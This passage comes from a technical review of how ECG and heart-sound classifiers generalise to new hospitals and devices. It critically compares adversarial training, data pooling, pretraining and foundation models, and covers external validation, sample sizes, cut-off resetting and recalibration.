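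The team recognised that adversarial training might erase signs of the disease. They split each collection into normal and abnormal ECGs and trained the network to distinguish the four resulting classes. The network therefore has to learn differences between normal and abnormal ECGs within each collection, but separating the Chagas classes from the others still means separating SaMi-Trop from PTB-XL.

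The competition score was the share of all Chagas cases that ranked in the top 5% of ECGs. The network averaged 0.824 in cross-validation but scored 0.173 on the hidden test data, which placed it 31st of 41 teams. The cross-validation score is hard to interpret because about 7% of the training ECGs were positive, so a fold with the same mix could not score above 0.72. Dong and colleagues give no result for the same network without adversarial training, so the effect of that training is unknown.

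### The Ballas and Diou benchmark

*Domain Generalization in Biosignal Classification* (2020) was an early test of domain generalisation on heart sounds, with the PhysioNet databases as known sources and recordings of mothers, fetuses and animals as unseen ones. In the fetal recordings, "abnormal" meant a high heart rate, so the diagnosis being predicted changed along with the source.

Ballas and Diou (2023) built a more standard benchmark in *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification*. Its ECG part has 37,749 recordings and 24 diagnoses. The networks trained on Chinese and German collections, with 20% of those recordings held out to test them on familiar sources. Recordings from St Petersburg and the US state of Georgia were used to test them on new sources.

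They compared ordinary training with CORAL, MMD, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and representation self-challenging (RSC). IRM trains the network to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every source. RSC repeatedly hides the features with the most influence on the output, so that the network has to use others. They also tested their own design, BioDG, which passes features from many layers to the final classifier instead of only those from the last layer. The table gives macro F1 as a percentage for two sizes of residual network.

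| Method | Larger network, familiar | Larger network, new | Smaller network, familiar | Smaller network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.1 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| CORAL | 28.4 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| MMD | 28.5 | 20.3 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| IRM | 6.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| RSC | 12.8 | 9.3 | 22.1 | 7.4 |
| BioDG | 40.4 | 22.8 | 38.5 | 22.4 |

(The paper's summary rows for the two networks appear to be swapped. The order here agrees closely with the averages of its scores for individual diagnoses.)

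CORAL and MMD were slightly better than ordinary training on new data with the larger network and worse with the smaller one. BioDG was best throughout, but with the larger network its advantage over ordinary training fell from 9.3 points on familiar data to 3.3 on new data. It seems to be a better classifier in general, though it lost more accuracy than ordinary training did in the move to new data.

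The comparison probably disadvantaged the established methods. Ballas and Diou took each method's specific settings from the original papers, most of which dealt with photographs, but experimented with BioDG's design on these signals. They also describe CORAL, MMD and IRM as methods that don't need source labels, although all three normally work by comparing sources, so it is unclear which groups of recordings the penalties were applied to compare.

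Some of the scores suggest training failed outright. IRM scored 80.94 for sinus rhythm on familiar data with both networks, and CORAL and MMD had the same score. This would happen if all of them labelled every ECG as sinus rhythm. A different cut-off might have helped, but F1 at a single cut-off does not show whether the networks still ranked the ECGs correctly.

The EEG part gave similar results. Networks trained to classify emotions in recordings from two countries were tested on recordings from a third, with ten repetitions. Averaged over the three countries, accuracy was 54.7% with ordinary training, between 54.8% and 55.3% with IRM, CORAL and MMD, and 59.0% with BioDG. *SleepBand* (2026), which held out each of five sleep EEG datasets in turn, also found that its own method outperformed the established ones, and suggests that general-purpose methods may not suit differences in spectra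 and recording equipment.

### Newer comparisons with ordinary training

A fair comparison between ordinary training and its alternatives would use the same network, data and tuning effort for each. Such comparisons are still rare for ECG and heart sounds. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) notes that results from separate publications cannot replace them, because the networks, patient splits and training methods all differ at once.

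Bektanov (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification*, came closer to a fair test. This master's thesis trained the same residual network with and without adversarial training on four groups of ECG collections and tested it on a fifth. The table gives macro AUROC with all the training data:

| Collection left out | Ordinary training | Adversarial, preset λ | Adversarial, λ chosen on validation data |
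|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC (China) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Shandong (China) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Georgia (US) | 0.92 | 0.92 | not tested |
| PTB and PTB-XL (Germany) | 0.93 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Chapman–Shaoxing and Ningbo (China) | 0.94 | 0.94 | not tested |

Adversarial training with λ preset to 0.05, a value from earlier work, gained 0.01 or 0.02 on CPSC and Shandong and nothing on the other three collections. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Choosing λ on validation data instead halved the gain on CPSC and turned the gain on Shandong into a decrease.

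The validation recordings came from the training sources, where every λ from 0.01 to 1 gave an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.97, so they were almost no help in choosing a value that would work at a new hospital. Ordinary training did not get a matching search, but the extra tuning did not help the adversarial network. Bektanov also tested MixStyle, which blends the averages and spreads of internal features from different recordings to imitate new sources. On Shandong it scored 0.94 with its preset strength and 0.92 after tuning, both below ordinary training.

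Wang and Lu (2026), in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, avoided unequal tuning by fixing the other settings in advance. They trained a small network that used 38 hand-designed ECG measurements on about 70% of 7,371 PTB-XL recordings, either without alignment or with an MMD penalty at one of three strengths that differed a hundredfold. Across the four versions, AUROC on a Chinese collection ranged only from 0.742 to 0.754. Changing only the random seed gave AUROC a standard deviation of 0.006, so the penalty had no discernible effect. Hand-designed measurements may leave less for alignment to correct than raw waveforms would.

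## More varied training data and large-scale pretraining

Alignment penalties helped little in the fairest ECG comparisons. Collecting data from more sources is a more direct way to make source-specific features less useful to a network, because equipment associated with disease at one hospital may not be associated with it at another.

### What a second hospital changes

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs. One indicates whether there is a murmur and matches the diagnosis in 80% of recordings at every hospital. The other indicates the type of stethoscope. It matches the diagnosis in 90% of recordings at hospital A, because staff there use one type mostly for sick patients, but in only 30% at hospital B.

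Code each input and the diagnosis as +1 or −1, and let half the patients be abnormal. Let r be the average product of the murmur input and the diagnosis, and ρ the same average for the stethoscope input. If the two inputs make their errors independently, the weights that minimise the squared error are

w_murmur = r(1 − ρ²) / (1 − r²ρ²)

w_stethoscope = ρ(1 − r²) / (1 − r²ρ²)

An agreement rate of 80% gives r = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the stethoscope, ρ is 0.8 at hospital A and −0.4 at hospital B, which averages 0.2 if both hospitals contribute equal numbers of recordings. At hospital C, the stethoscope is unrelated to disease.

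| Training data | Murmur weight | Stethoscope weight | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.28 | 0.67 | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| A and B equally | 0.58 | 0.13 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Data from more patients at A would give a more precise estimate of ρ, but ρ would still be 0.8, so the model would still rely more on the stethoscope than on the murmur. Adding data from B makes the model rely more on the murmur. It also lowers accuracy at A by ten points, so a developer who tested only at A would prefer the model trained on A alone, even though it is worse.

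A deep network could keep the shortcut by recognising the hospital and relying on the stethoscope only at A. That would give it 90% at A and 80% at B, so ordinary training favours this strategy. Each additional hospital requires another such exception, so the strategy is harder to learn with many hospitals.

If pooled datasets differ in disease prevalence, as the six PhysioNet/CinC 2016 databases do, a network can also learn a shortcut, predicting the label from the recording's source. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* therefore bases its main claims on differences between networks tested on the same recordings, not on their absolute scores.

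### Pooling four heart sound collections

In 2024, Han and colleagues tested pooling with HMS-Net, the spectrogram network that Ladislaus and colleagues later used in their noise tests. They removed its inputs for age, sex, height and weight, which some collections lack. They used four collections:

- CirCor
- PhysioNet/CinC 2016
- PASCAL, with 176 clips from a phone app and 656 from a digital stethoscope in a Brazilian clinic
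- ZCHSound, with one recording from each of 1,259 children, including 318 lower-quality recordings from newborns

The researchers resampled everything to 2,000 Hz and reduced all the labels to "normal" and "abnormal". The network labelled a recording abnormal if more than a third of its segments were abnormal, and a patient abnormal if any recording was. They then ran four tests:

1. **Within-corpus:** five-fold cross-validation inside each collection.
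2. **Cross-corpus:** training on one collection and testing on another, averaged over the three possible training collections.
3. **Pooled data:** training one network on three collections and testing it on the fourth.
4. **Pooled decisions:** training a separate network on each of three collections and taking their majority vote on the fourth.

Their sensitivities and specificities give these balanced accuracies:

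| Test collection | Within-corpus | Cross-corpus | Pooled data | Pooled decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CirCor | 63.8% | 54.3% | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| PhysioNet/CinC 2016 | 89.8% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| PASCAL | 67.9% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| ZCHSound | 85.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 65.1% |

Pooling the data clearly helped only on CirCor, where it closed about three quarters of the gap between cross-corpus and within-corpus performance. Specificity there rose from 29.0% to 61.7%, while sensitivity fell from 79.5% to 61.6%. On the other three collections, balanced accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. Han and colleagues' conclusion that pooled data outperform single-source training therefore rests largely on CirCor.

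Voting was no better overall. On CirCor, the three networks together flagged 97.6% of abnormal patients but also 96.3% of normal ones. Voting beat pooled data on PASCAL and ZCHSound, but its 50.3% on PASCAL was about chance.

The cross-corpus column is an average, so the best single training collection may have matched or beaten the pool. The pool of three collections is also larger than any one of them, so even the gain on CirCor may not come from variety. Without AUROCs, it is unclear how much of each loss a better cut-off would have recovered.

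Pooling may have helped so little because the collections were labeled differently. For CirCor, the researchers predicted the clinical outcome instead of the murmur label. They counted extra heartbeats as abnormal in PASCAL, and in ZCHSound they counted patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers that usually causes no murmur. In the two-hospital example, pooling works because the murmur agrees with the diagnosis equally well at both hospitals. These four collections may contain no such reliable feature, in which case adding sources removes the shortcut but leaves the model little else to learn from.

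### Leaving out a hospital in Alberta

A large Canadian ECG study found almost no loss in performance at an unfamiliar hospital. In *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024) used 1.6 million twelve-lead ECGs from 244,077 adults in Alberta. They trained a residual network to predict 15 diagnoses from the ECG, age and sex. On held-out patients from the same hospitals, the mean AUROC was 0.848, ranging from 0.690 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) to 0.955 for one type of heart attack.

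The ECGs came from 14 hospitals, two of which supplied more than 450,000 each. The researchers held out each of these two in turn for testing, trained on the other 13, and removed every patient who had attended both the test hospital and a training hospital. Compared with the main result, mean AUROC rose by 1.38% at one hospital and fell by 1.34% at the other.

Those changes are not a pure measure of transfer loss, because they compare different groups of patients. The rise at one hospital probably means that its cases were easier. A stricter test would score the same hospital's patients twice, with a network that had trained on other patients from that hospital and with one that had not. Even so, the contrast with heart sounds is large, and the two studies differ in at least four ways:

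- **Scale.** Kalmady and colleagues had about 300 times as many ECGs as there are recordings in CirCor, the largest of the four heart sound collections.
- **Equipment.** Every ECG came from a Philips machine, whereas the heart sounds came from phones and several kinds of stethoscope.
- **Labels.** All 14 hospitals used the same diagnostic coding system, in the same province.
- **Patients.** The hospitals belonged to one public health system and treated adults, while the heart sound collections mix screened children, newborns and adults with heart disease.

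Kalmady and colleagues acknowledge that all sites in a single health system can share the same biases, and that they found no suitable outside dataset with matching labels. Their result suggests that a new building and new staff reduce performance only slightly if the machines and coding rules stay the same. It doesn't show how well the network would perform on another manufacturer's ECGs.

Bektanov's networks kept AUROCs of at least 0.90 on collections from other countries, which is more encouraging on that point. Those tests used diagnoses that doctors read from the ECG, which are easier to define consistently than an "abnormal" heart sound.

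### How pretraining learns without diagnoses

Most hospitals have far more recordings than reliable labels. Contrastive and masked pretraining let developers use the unlabelled recordings. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of each method.

Their contrastive method works like the one Ballas and colleagues used on heart sounds, but it pairs two neighbouring segments of an ECG instead of two altered copies. The encoder can match the segments using anything they share that other patients' ECGs lack, such as the shape of the QRS complex or the frequency response of the ECG machine.

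Their masked method, like RELAY's, hides parts of the ECG. It assigns each heartbeat to the closest entry in a fixed catalogue of waveforms and trains the network to predict the entries of hidden beats from the visible ones. Only errors on hidden beats count towards the loss. The network has to learn how one beat relates to the next, which requires information about rhythm and waveform but no diagnosis.

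Li and colleagues pretrained more than 120 networks, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on up to 2.3 million ECGs from CODE, a Brazilian collection. They compared supervised pretraining, which uses diagnoses, with two other pretraining methods. To test each network on another dataset, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output using that dataset's labels.

They then modelled how progress on CODE carries over. Excess loss is the amount by which a network's loss exceeds the lowest value that the fitted curves predict. The relation is

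excess loss on new data ≈ K × (excess loss on CODE)^κ

Halving the excess loss on CODE reduced it on other data by only 9% with supervised pretraining (average κ about 0.13), 17% with contrastive pretraining (0.27) and 28% with masked pretraining (0.47). Excess loss therefore falls by a smaller proportion on new data than during pretraining, especially when pretraining uses diagnoses.

Residual convolutional networks generally had the lowest loss on new data with either kind of pretraining, and masked transformers overtook them only at very large sizes, so a higher κ does not mean a lower loss. Li and colleagues avoided combining collections because recordings and patients differ so much between them. The study therefore measures the benefit of more data from one source, not of more sources.

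### When pooled pretraining learns the machine

*Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* tested the effect of pretraining on data from more sources. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues pretrained encoders on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. Their contrastive method matches two ECGs from the same patient instead of two pieces of one ECG. They then froze each encoder and trained a small network on its output to predict age and sex, the only labels available in every cohort.

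They began with five encoders, one pretrained on each cohort and one on all four. They trained and tested the small network within each of five labelled cohorts, with 10,000 training ECGs each time, and averaged the results:

| Pretraining cohort | Patients | ECGs per patient | Sex, AUROC | Age, average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (hospital) | 127,041 | 8.7 | 0.942 | 8.19 |
| Nashville (hospital) | 252,306 | 5.6 | 0.942 | 8.20 |
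| Brazil (primary care) | 424,577 | 2.6 | 0.934 | 8.40 |
| Shanghai (primary care) | 420,956 | 3.7 | 0.924 | 8.23 |
| All four | 1,224,880 | 4.2 | 0.955 | 7.86 |

Encoders trained on the hospital cohorts were slightly better than those trained on the larger, healthier cohorts. Khattak and colleagues suggest that this is because sicker patients have a wider range of ECG waveforms. But the hospital patients also had more ECGs each, which gives contrastive training more varied pairs, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

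The encoder pretrained on all four cohorts was the best in this test, but it failed badly in the next one. The researchers trained the small network on Boston labels alone and tested it on the other cohorts. They compared two ways of filling the pretraining batches, with ECGs from all four cohorts or from one cohort at a time:

| Test cohort | Used in pretraining? | Sex, mixed batches | Sex, single-cohort batches | Age error, mixed | Age error, single-cohort |
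|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Yes | 0.939 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Brazil | Yes | 0.600 | 0.935 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 0.659 | 0.942 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| UK Biobank | No | 0.974 | 0.977 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| PTB-XL | No | 0.937 | 0.947 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different values for Brazil and Shanghai.)

With mixed batches, the collapse occurred on the Brazilian and Shanghai cohorts, which the encoder had processed during pretraining, but not on the two unfamiliar cohorts. Pretraining had apparently led the encoder to place the Brazilian and Shanghai ECGs in separate regions of its output, where a classifier fitted to Boston ECGs produced meaningless results. A plot of the encoder's output showed separate clusters for these cohorts, with the Brazilian ECGs split into two clusters by type of recording device.

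A rough calculation shows why mixed batches encourage this. Each batch contained 1,024 ECGs, so an encoder that gave each of the 1,023 candidates an equal probability of being the partner would have a loss of 10 bits. If batches reflect the numbers of patients in the four cohorts, recognising the cohort alone lowers the loss to about 8.1 bits. In a single-cohort batch, recognising the cohort doesn't lower the loss, because every candidate comes from the same cohort.

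Single-cohort batches restored AUROC to at least 0.935 everywhere. They are easy to use because they require only a record of where each ECG came from. In principle, recognising the device can still help the model within a cohort that uses two kinds of device, although the Brazilian clusters disappeared from the plot.

The second experiment has no encoder pretrained on Boston data alone, so it does not show that, even with the remedy, pretraining on four sources transfers better than pretraining on one. Age and sex are also easier to define consistently than disease. Khattak and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, and training the whole network further might have repaired some of the damage.

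### ECG models with few labels

Foundation models reduce the number of labels a task needs, but most of the evidence uses labels from the same dataset as the test recordings. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) compared eight foundation models with S4, a small network designed for long signals and trained from scratch. On a dataset of ECGs labelled from heart ultrasound, they estimated how many labels three of the models needed to match S4 trained on 250 to 1,000 labels. ECGFounder needed 30% to 62% as many labels as S4, ECG-CPC 21% to 40%, and ECG-JEPA 11% to 42%.

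The paper's summary reports a 3.3- to 9-fold reduction in labels, based on the best case for each model, but the full range was 1.6- to 9-fold. The choice of model also matters, because four of the eight generally failed to beat S4 at ordinary adult ECG interpretation when trained with all the labels. ECG-CPC led in five of the seven task categories with only 3.8 million parameters, while some of the others have more than 90 million. Al-Masud and colleagues note that all their tests were in-distribution.

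Li and colleagues also compared published foundation models with networks trained from scratch, using all available training labels. The table gives the AUROCs of the best small network, InceptionTime, and two foundation models. MIMIC is a collection from an American hospital.

| Test | InceptionTime (0.5 million) | ECGFounder (31 million) | ECG-FM (91 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, average of five tasks | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.913 |
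| CPSC 2018 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Structural heart disease | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC, sex | 0.778 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| MIMIC, intensive care | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| MIMIC, death | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.863 |

On the usual ECG diagnoses in the top two rows, the small network did nearly as well as models 60 and 180 times its size. The large gains were all on MIMIC. ECG-FM had an advantage there because its pretraining included MIMIC recordings, but ECGFounder, which trained on a different collection, also gained a great deal.

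When labels are scarce, small networks also do worse than pretrained ones on the usual diagnoses. Abreu and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch were competitive on PTB-XL and CPSC 2018 with all the training data, but much worse with 5% or 10% of it. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from pretraining on ultrasound-based labels. Its best pretrained model scored 81.7 with 10% of the labels, while its network without pretraining scored only 76.1 with all of them. However, the network without pretraining was a weak baseline. It scored 83.6 on CPSC 2018 with all the labels, while small networks in Li and colleagues' tests reached about 96.

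*CardioLoom* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a clinic with no labels of its own. Its developers used written ECG reports in pretraining, then trained the model on a small share of the patients from their own dataset and tested it on outside cohorts as well. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve:

| Share of patients with labels | Supervised control, internal | DeepECG-SSL, internal | CardioLoom, internal | DeepECG-SSL, external | CardioLoom, external |
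|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.206 | 0.374 | 0.420 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| 10% | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.559 | 0.394 | 0.401 |

Internally, CardioLoom with 10% of the patients slightly outperformed the control with all of them (0.549). With 1% of the patients, its lead over DeepECG-SSL, another pretrained model, shrank from 0.046 internally to 0.016 externally, and the order reversed in some external cohorts. The internal and external results cover different sets of diagnoses, so the difference between them does not measure transfer loss. One foundation model's lead over another on familiar data is evidently a poor guide to which one a new hospital should choose. Pretraining also does not guarantee robustness to a larger change, as the results on footballers and single-lead recordings showed.

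### Heart sound models with few labels

The evidence for heart sounds is much weaker. Large audio models trained on other sounds help only a little. In *Foundation Model Hidden Representations for Heart Rate Estimation from Auscultation* (2025), six such models estimated heart rate about as well as ordinary spectrogram features. In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025), a model trained only on breathing and lung sounds did well on those sounds but had an AUROC of just 0.605 for murmurs. Pretraining apparently has to include heart sounds, and few recordings of them are available.

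*SS-DPPN* reports that contrastive pretraining on heart sounds cuts the number of labels needed by about a factor of three. With 25% of CirCor's labels, the pretrained network performed slightly better than a supervised network with 75%. Pretraining, training and testing all used CirCor, so the result applies to one stethoscope model and one population.

Ballas and colleagues' test is more relevant because they trained classifiers on the small PASCAL collection and tested them on two larger ones. Contrastive pretraining on five collections raised accuracy from 52.0% to 67.1% on PhysioNet/CinC 2016 and from 51.3% to 62.1% on CirCor, compared with training the same network from scratch. As in most of their tests, the pretraining included unlabelled recordings from the test collections. Even with pretraining, the classifiers were less accurate than always giving the more common answer would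 have been.

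## External validation and adaptation to a new site

External validation tests an unchanged model on data from an outside source to measure how much accuracy it loses. A hospital can use the result to choose between models, repair one, or decide not to use any. The test is necessary because augmentation, alignment and pretraining do not reliably prevent the loss.

### What each kind of test can reveal

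| Test data | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients, same hospital and period | Memorised patients and noise | Shortcuts that also work in the test data |
| A later period at the same hospital | Effects of new machines, software updates and changed coding habits | Anything that stayed the same there |
| Another hospital | The combined effect of different patients, labels and equipment | Which of these caused a loss |
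| Another device, ideally on the same patients | The effect of the hardware and its filters | Differences between populations |
| Prospective use, ideally in a randomised trial | Whether recordings are usable, staff act on the results and patients benefit | Performance at hospitals outside the trial |

Passing a test lower in the table doesn't imply passing those above it. Kalmady and colleagues' network did well at unfamiliar hospitals in Alberta, but all those hospitals used Philips machines. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective study of more than 22,000 ECGs in which an algorithm increased the number of patients diagnosed with a weakly pumping left ventricle. But that study took place at the Mayo Clinic, where researchers had developed the algorithm.

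Few ECG applications have reached the last row. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, found the strongest evidence for speeding up the treatment of one type of heart attack and for screening for a weakly pumping left ventricle. For both uses, prospective or randomised studies showed faster care or more diagnoses. Applications for valve disease, cardiac amyloidosis and predicting future atrial fibrillation are mostly still at the validation stage.

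### One diagnosis at many hospitals

The Mayo Clinic's algorithm uses a twelve-lead ECG to detect a low ejection fraction, meaning that the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Carter and colleagues tested a commercial version at four other US health systems, in Massachusetts, New York, South Dakota and Utah. Regulators had required sites other than the main training sites. The team fixed the network and its cut-off before the test, and the algorithm would pass only if the 95% intervals for sensitivity and specificity both lay above 80%.

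The sites supplied records of 16,000 patients who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound within 30 days of each other. The software rejected 2,040 of the ECGs, 1,719 of them because of the machine's low-pass filter setting. Of the other 13,960 patients, 1,096 had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The algorithm detected these patients with an AUROC of 0.919, a sensitivity of 84.5% (82.2–86.6%) and a specificity of 83.6% (82.9–84.2%), so it passed. Three sites used General Electric machines and one used Philips, and performance did not differ significantly between the sites.

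Counting every refused ECG as an error lowers the sensitivity to 76.5% and the specificity to 72.7%, both below the 80% criterion. Carter and colleagues call these results robust, but a hospital whose machines use an incompatible filter setting would get no answer for many patients unless staff could change the setting. The company that markets the software funded the study, and some of the researchers helped invent the algorithm.

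An earlier version of the algorithm did much worse in Russia. In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) tested it on 4,277 people from the general population of two cities, defining disease as an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.93 at the Mayo Clinic. At the Mayo cut-off of 0.256, sensitivity fell from 86.3% to 26.9%, while specificity rose from 85.7% to 97.4%.

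Only 0.6% of the Russian participants had the condition, compared with 7.8% of the Mayo patients, and Attia and colleagues suggest that populations with low prevalence may need a lower cut-off. But lower prevalence alone cannot reduce sensitivity, which depends only on the scores of people with the disease. Those scores could have been lower in the Russian group because its ECGs came from machines with different filters, or because cases in the general population may be milder than those in a clinic.

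Internal tests can fail to identify the model that will travel better. Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, trained the same kind of network separately at four hospitals. Two of the networks had nearly identical internal scores:

| Training hospital | ECGs | Internal AUROC | AUROC at the other three hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
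| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 75,033 | 0.913 | 0.905–0.915 |
| Keio University, Tokyo | 30,836 | 0.914 | 0.849–0.877 |

At another Boston hospital, 41% of the patients flagged by the Brigham network had the disease, compared with 27% of those flagged by the Keio network, when cut-offs gave both networks 80% sensitivity. Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause of this difference. The Brigham network was trained on more than twice as many ECGs, and the hospitals also differed in patients and possibly in equipment.

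Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, pooled five external validations of such detectors, covering 101,875 patients, and found a combined sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 79%. Studies with higher sensitivity tended to have lower specificity (correlation −0.86), which suggests that much of the variation came from where each study placed its cut-off. Of the 20 studies in the full review, which also covers other heart diseases, 13 had a high risk of bias.

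### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a network detects 18 of the 20 diseased patients at a new clinic. If p is the observed sensitivity, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives this 95% interval for the true sensitivity:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Cases detected | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
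| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

The result from 20 cases is compatible with a network that misses anywhere from 3% to 30% of patients with the disease. Adding healthy patients to the test does not narrow this range. At a prevalence of 5%, a clinic would have to test about 4,000 people to find 200 cases.

The Russian study had only 26 cases, and the algorithm detected seven of them. The published interval for sensitivity is 11.6% to 47.8%, so the algorithm clearly lost sensitivity, but the size of the loss is uncertain. In one study in Barboza and colleagues' review, the model detected all six cases, but the exact interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 54%. Small numbers of healthy patients also make estimates of specificity uncertain. After augmentation, Abbott and colleagues' network correctly classified four of the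 seven normal heart sound recordings from Thessaloniki, which gives an interval of 25% to 84%.

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 cases and 200 non-cases can be too few, especially for checking whether predicted risks match observed ones. Because the number needed depends on how the model's scores are distributed, Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommends calculating it for each model and setting instead of using a general rule.

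Carter and colleagues expected a sensitivity of 85% and calculated that they needed 617 cases for a 90% chance of showing that it exceeded 80%. At a prevalence of 5%, that meant 12,340 patients, which they raised to 16,000 to allow for unusable ECGs. Even a study of this size gives precise estimates only for the hospitals it includes, because its confidence intervals do not account for differences between those hospitals and others.

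### Choosing a model on the external data

Because internal scores can be uninformative, a developer may want to try several networks on the external data and keep the best. The best network's score then tends to overestimate its true performance. Suppose ten networks each have a true sensitivity of 80% and make their errors independently. There is a 90% chance that at least one of them will detect 18 or more of 20 cases, so the developer would probably report a sensitivity of 90% or more. Networks usually share many of their errors, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

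Choosing a cut-off, a filter or the length of training on the external data has the same effect. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* tested an existing network on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from Leipzig. The AUROC of 0.88 is a straightforward external result, but the sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 77% are less straightforward because they use the cut-off that maximised their sum on the same data. The bias is probably small with so many patients, but the hospital could not have known that cut-off before collecting the ultrasounds.

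The remedy is to choose the model using data from one outside source and test it once on data from another, as the *WILDS* benchmark does. A hospital with only its own recordings can split them by patient, using one group to choose the model and the other to test it.

### Resetting the cut-off

Moving the cut-off is the simplest repair and requires no access to the network's weights. When Attia and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.256 to 0.0163, the algorithm detected 22 of the 26 Russian cases instead of seven. It also flagged 1,543 people, 36% of the total, of whom only 1.4% had the disease. The new cut-off restored sensitivity but could not restore the lost discrimination. The result is somewhat optimistic because the team chose and tested the cut-off on the same 26 cases.

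A cut-off based on few cases is imprecise even if nothing at the clinic changes. Suppose a clinic ranks its 20 labelled cases by score and places the cut-off just low enough to catch 18. If future cases come from the same population, the cut-off's true sensitivity follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 3, so it averages 86% and lies between 68% and 97% in 95% of such samples. A clinic that needs 90% sensitivity should therefore collect more cases or set a lower cut-off than its sample suggests.

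Some hospitals cannot change the cut-off themselves because their software does not show them a score. The software that Carter and colleagues tested, for example, reports only a positive or negative result, at the regulator's request.

### Recalibrating the scores

A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the disease. Calibration is separate from the choice of cut-off. In Russia, the algorithm flagged people with scores of at least 25.6%, the original cut-off, but only 5.9% of those flagged had the disease. The scores overestimated risk, yet the cut-off was too high to find most cases. Lowering the scores to reflect the low prevalence without also lowering the cut-off would have missed even more cases.

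Recalibration usually works on the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

new logit = a + b × old logit

Changing the intercept a raises or lowers every predicted risk, and a slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Platt scaling estimates both from labelled local recordings. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients by predicted risk and the AUROC stay the same.

Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, applied a public model called EchoNext-Mini, developed in New York, to 45,878 patients in Boston. The model predicts eleven abnormalities and whether a patient has any of them. For the combined prediction, AUROC was 0.820 on the New York test data and 0.790 in Boston. This small fall concealed larger ones:

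| Diagnosis | AUROC, New York | AUROC, Boston | Average predicted risk, Boston | Actual prevalence, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eleven | 0.820 | 0.790 | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| Low ejection fraction | 0.852 | 0.835 | 39.9% | 16.0% |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 | 40.4% | 5.1% |
| Mitral regurgitation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 37.4% | 8.8% |
| Pulmonic regurgitation | 0.832 | 0.723 | 28.0% | 1.6% |

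Otabor and colleagues found that the model gave inflated risks on its own New York test data as well as in Boston. In the New York data, the average predicted risk of aortic stenosis was 34.3%, against a prevalence of 5.3%. Running a model on its original test data also confirms that the new team has installed it correctly.

They largely corrected the risks without using any Boston diagnoses, by keeping b at 1 and setting a to the logit of each diagnosis's prevalence in the New York training data. For a diagnosis with a training prevalence of 5%, this changes a score of 40% to 3.4%. The rule is the prior-correction formula with an original prevalence of 50%, so it would suit a model whose training gave rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. It cannot correct for a difference in prevalence between New York and Boston.

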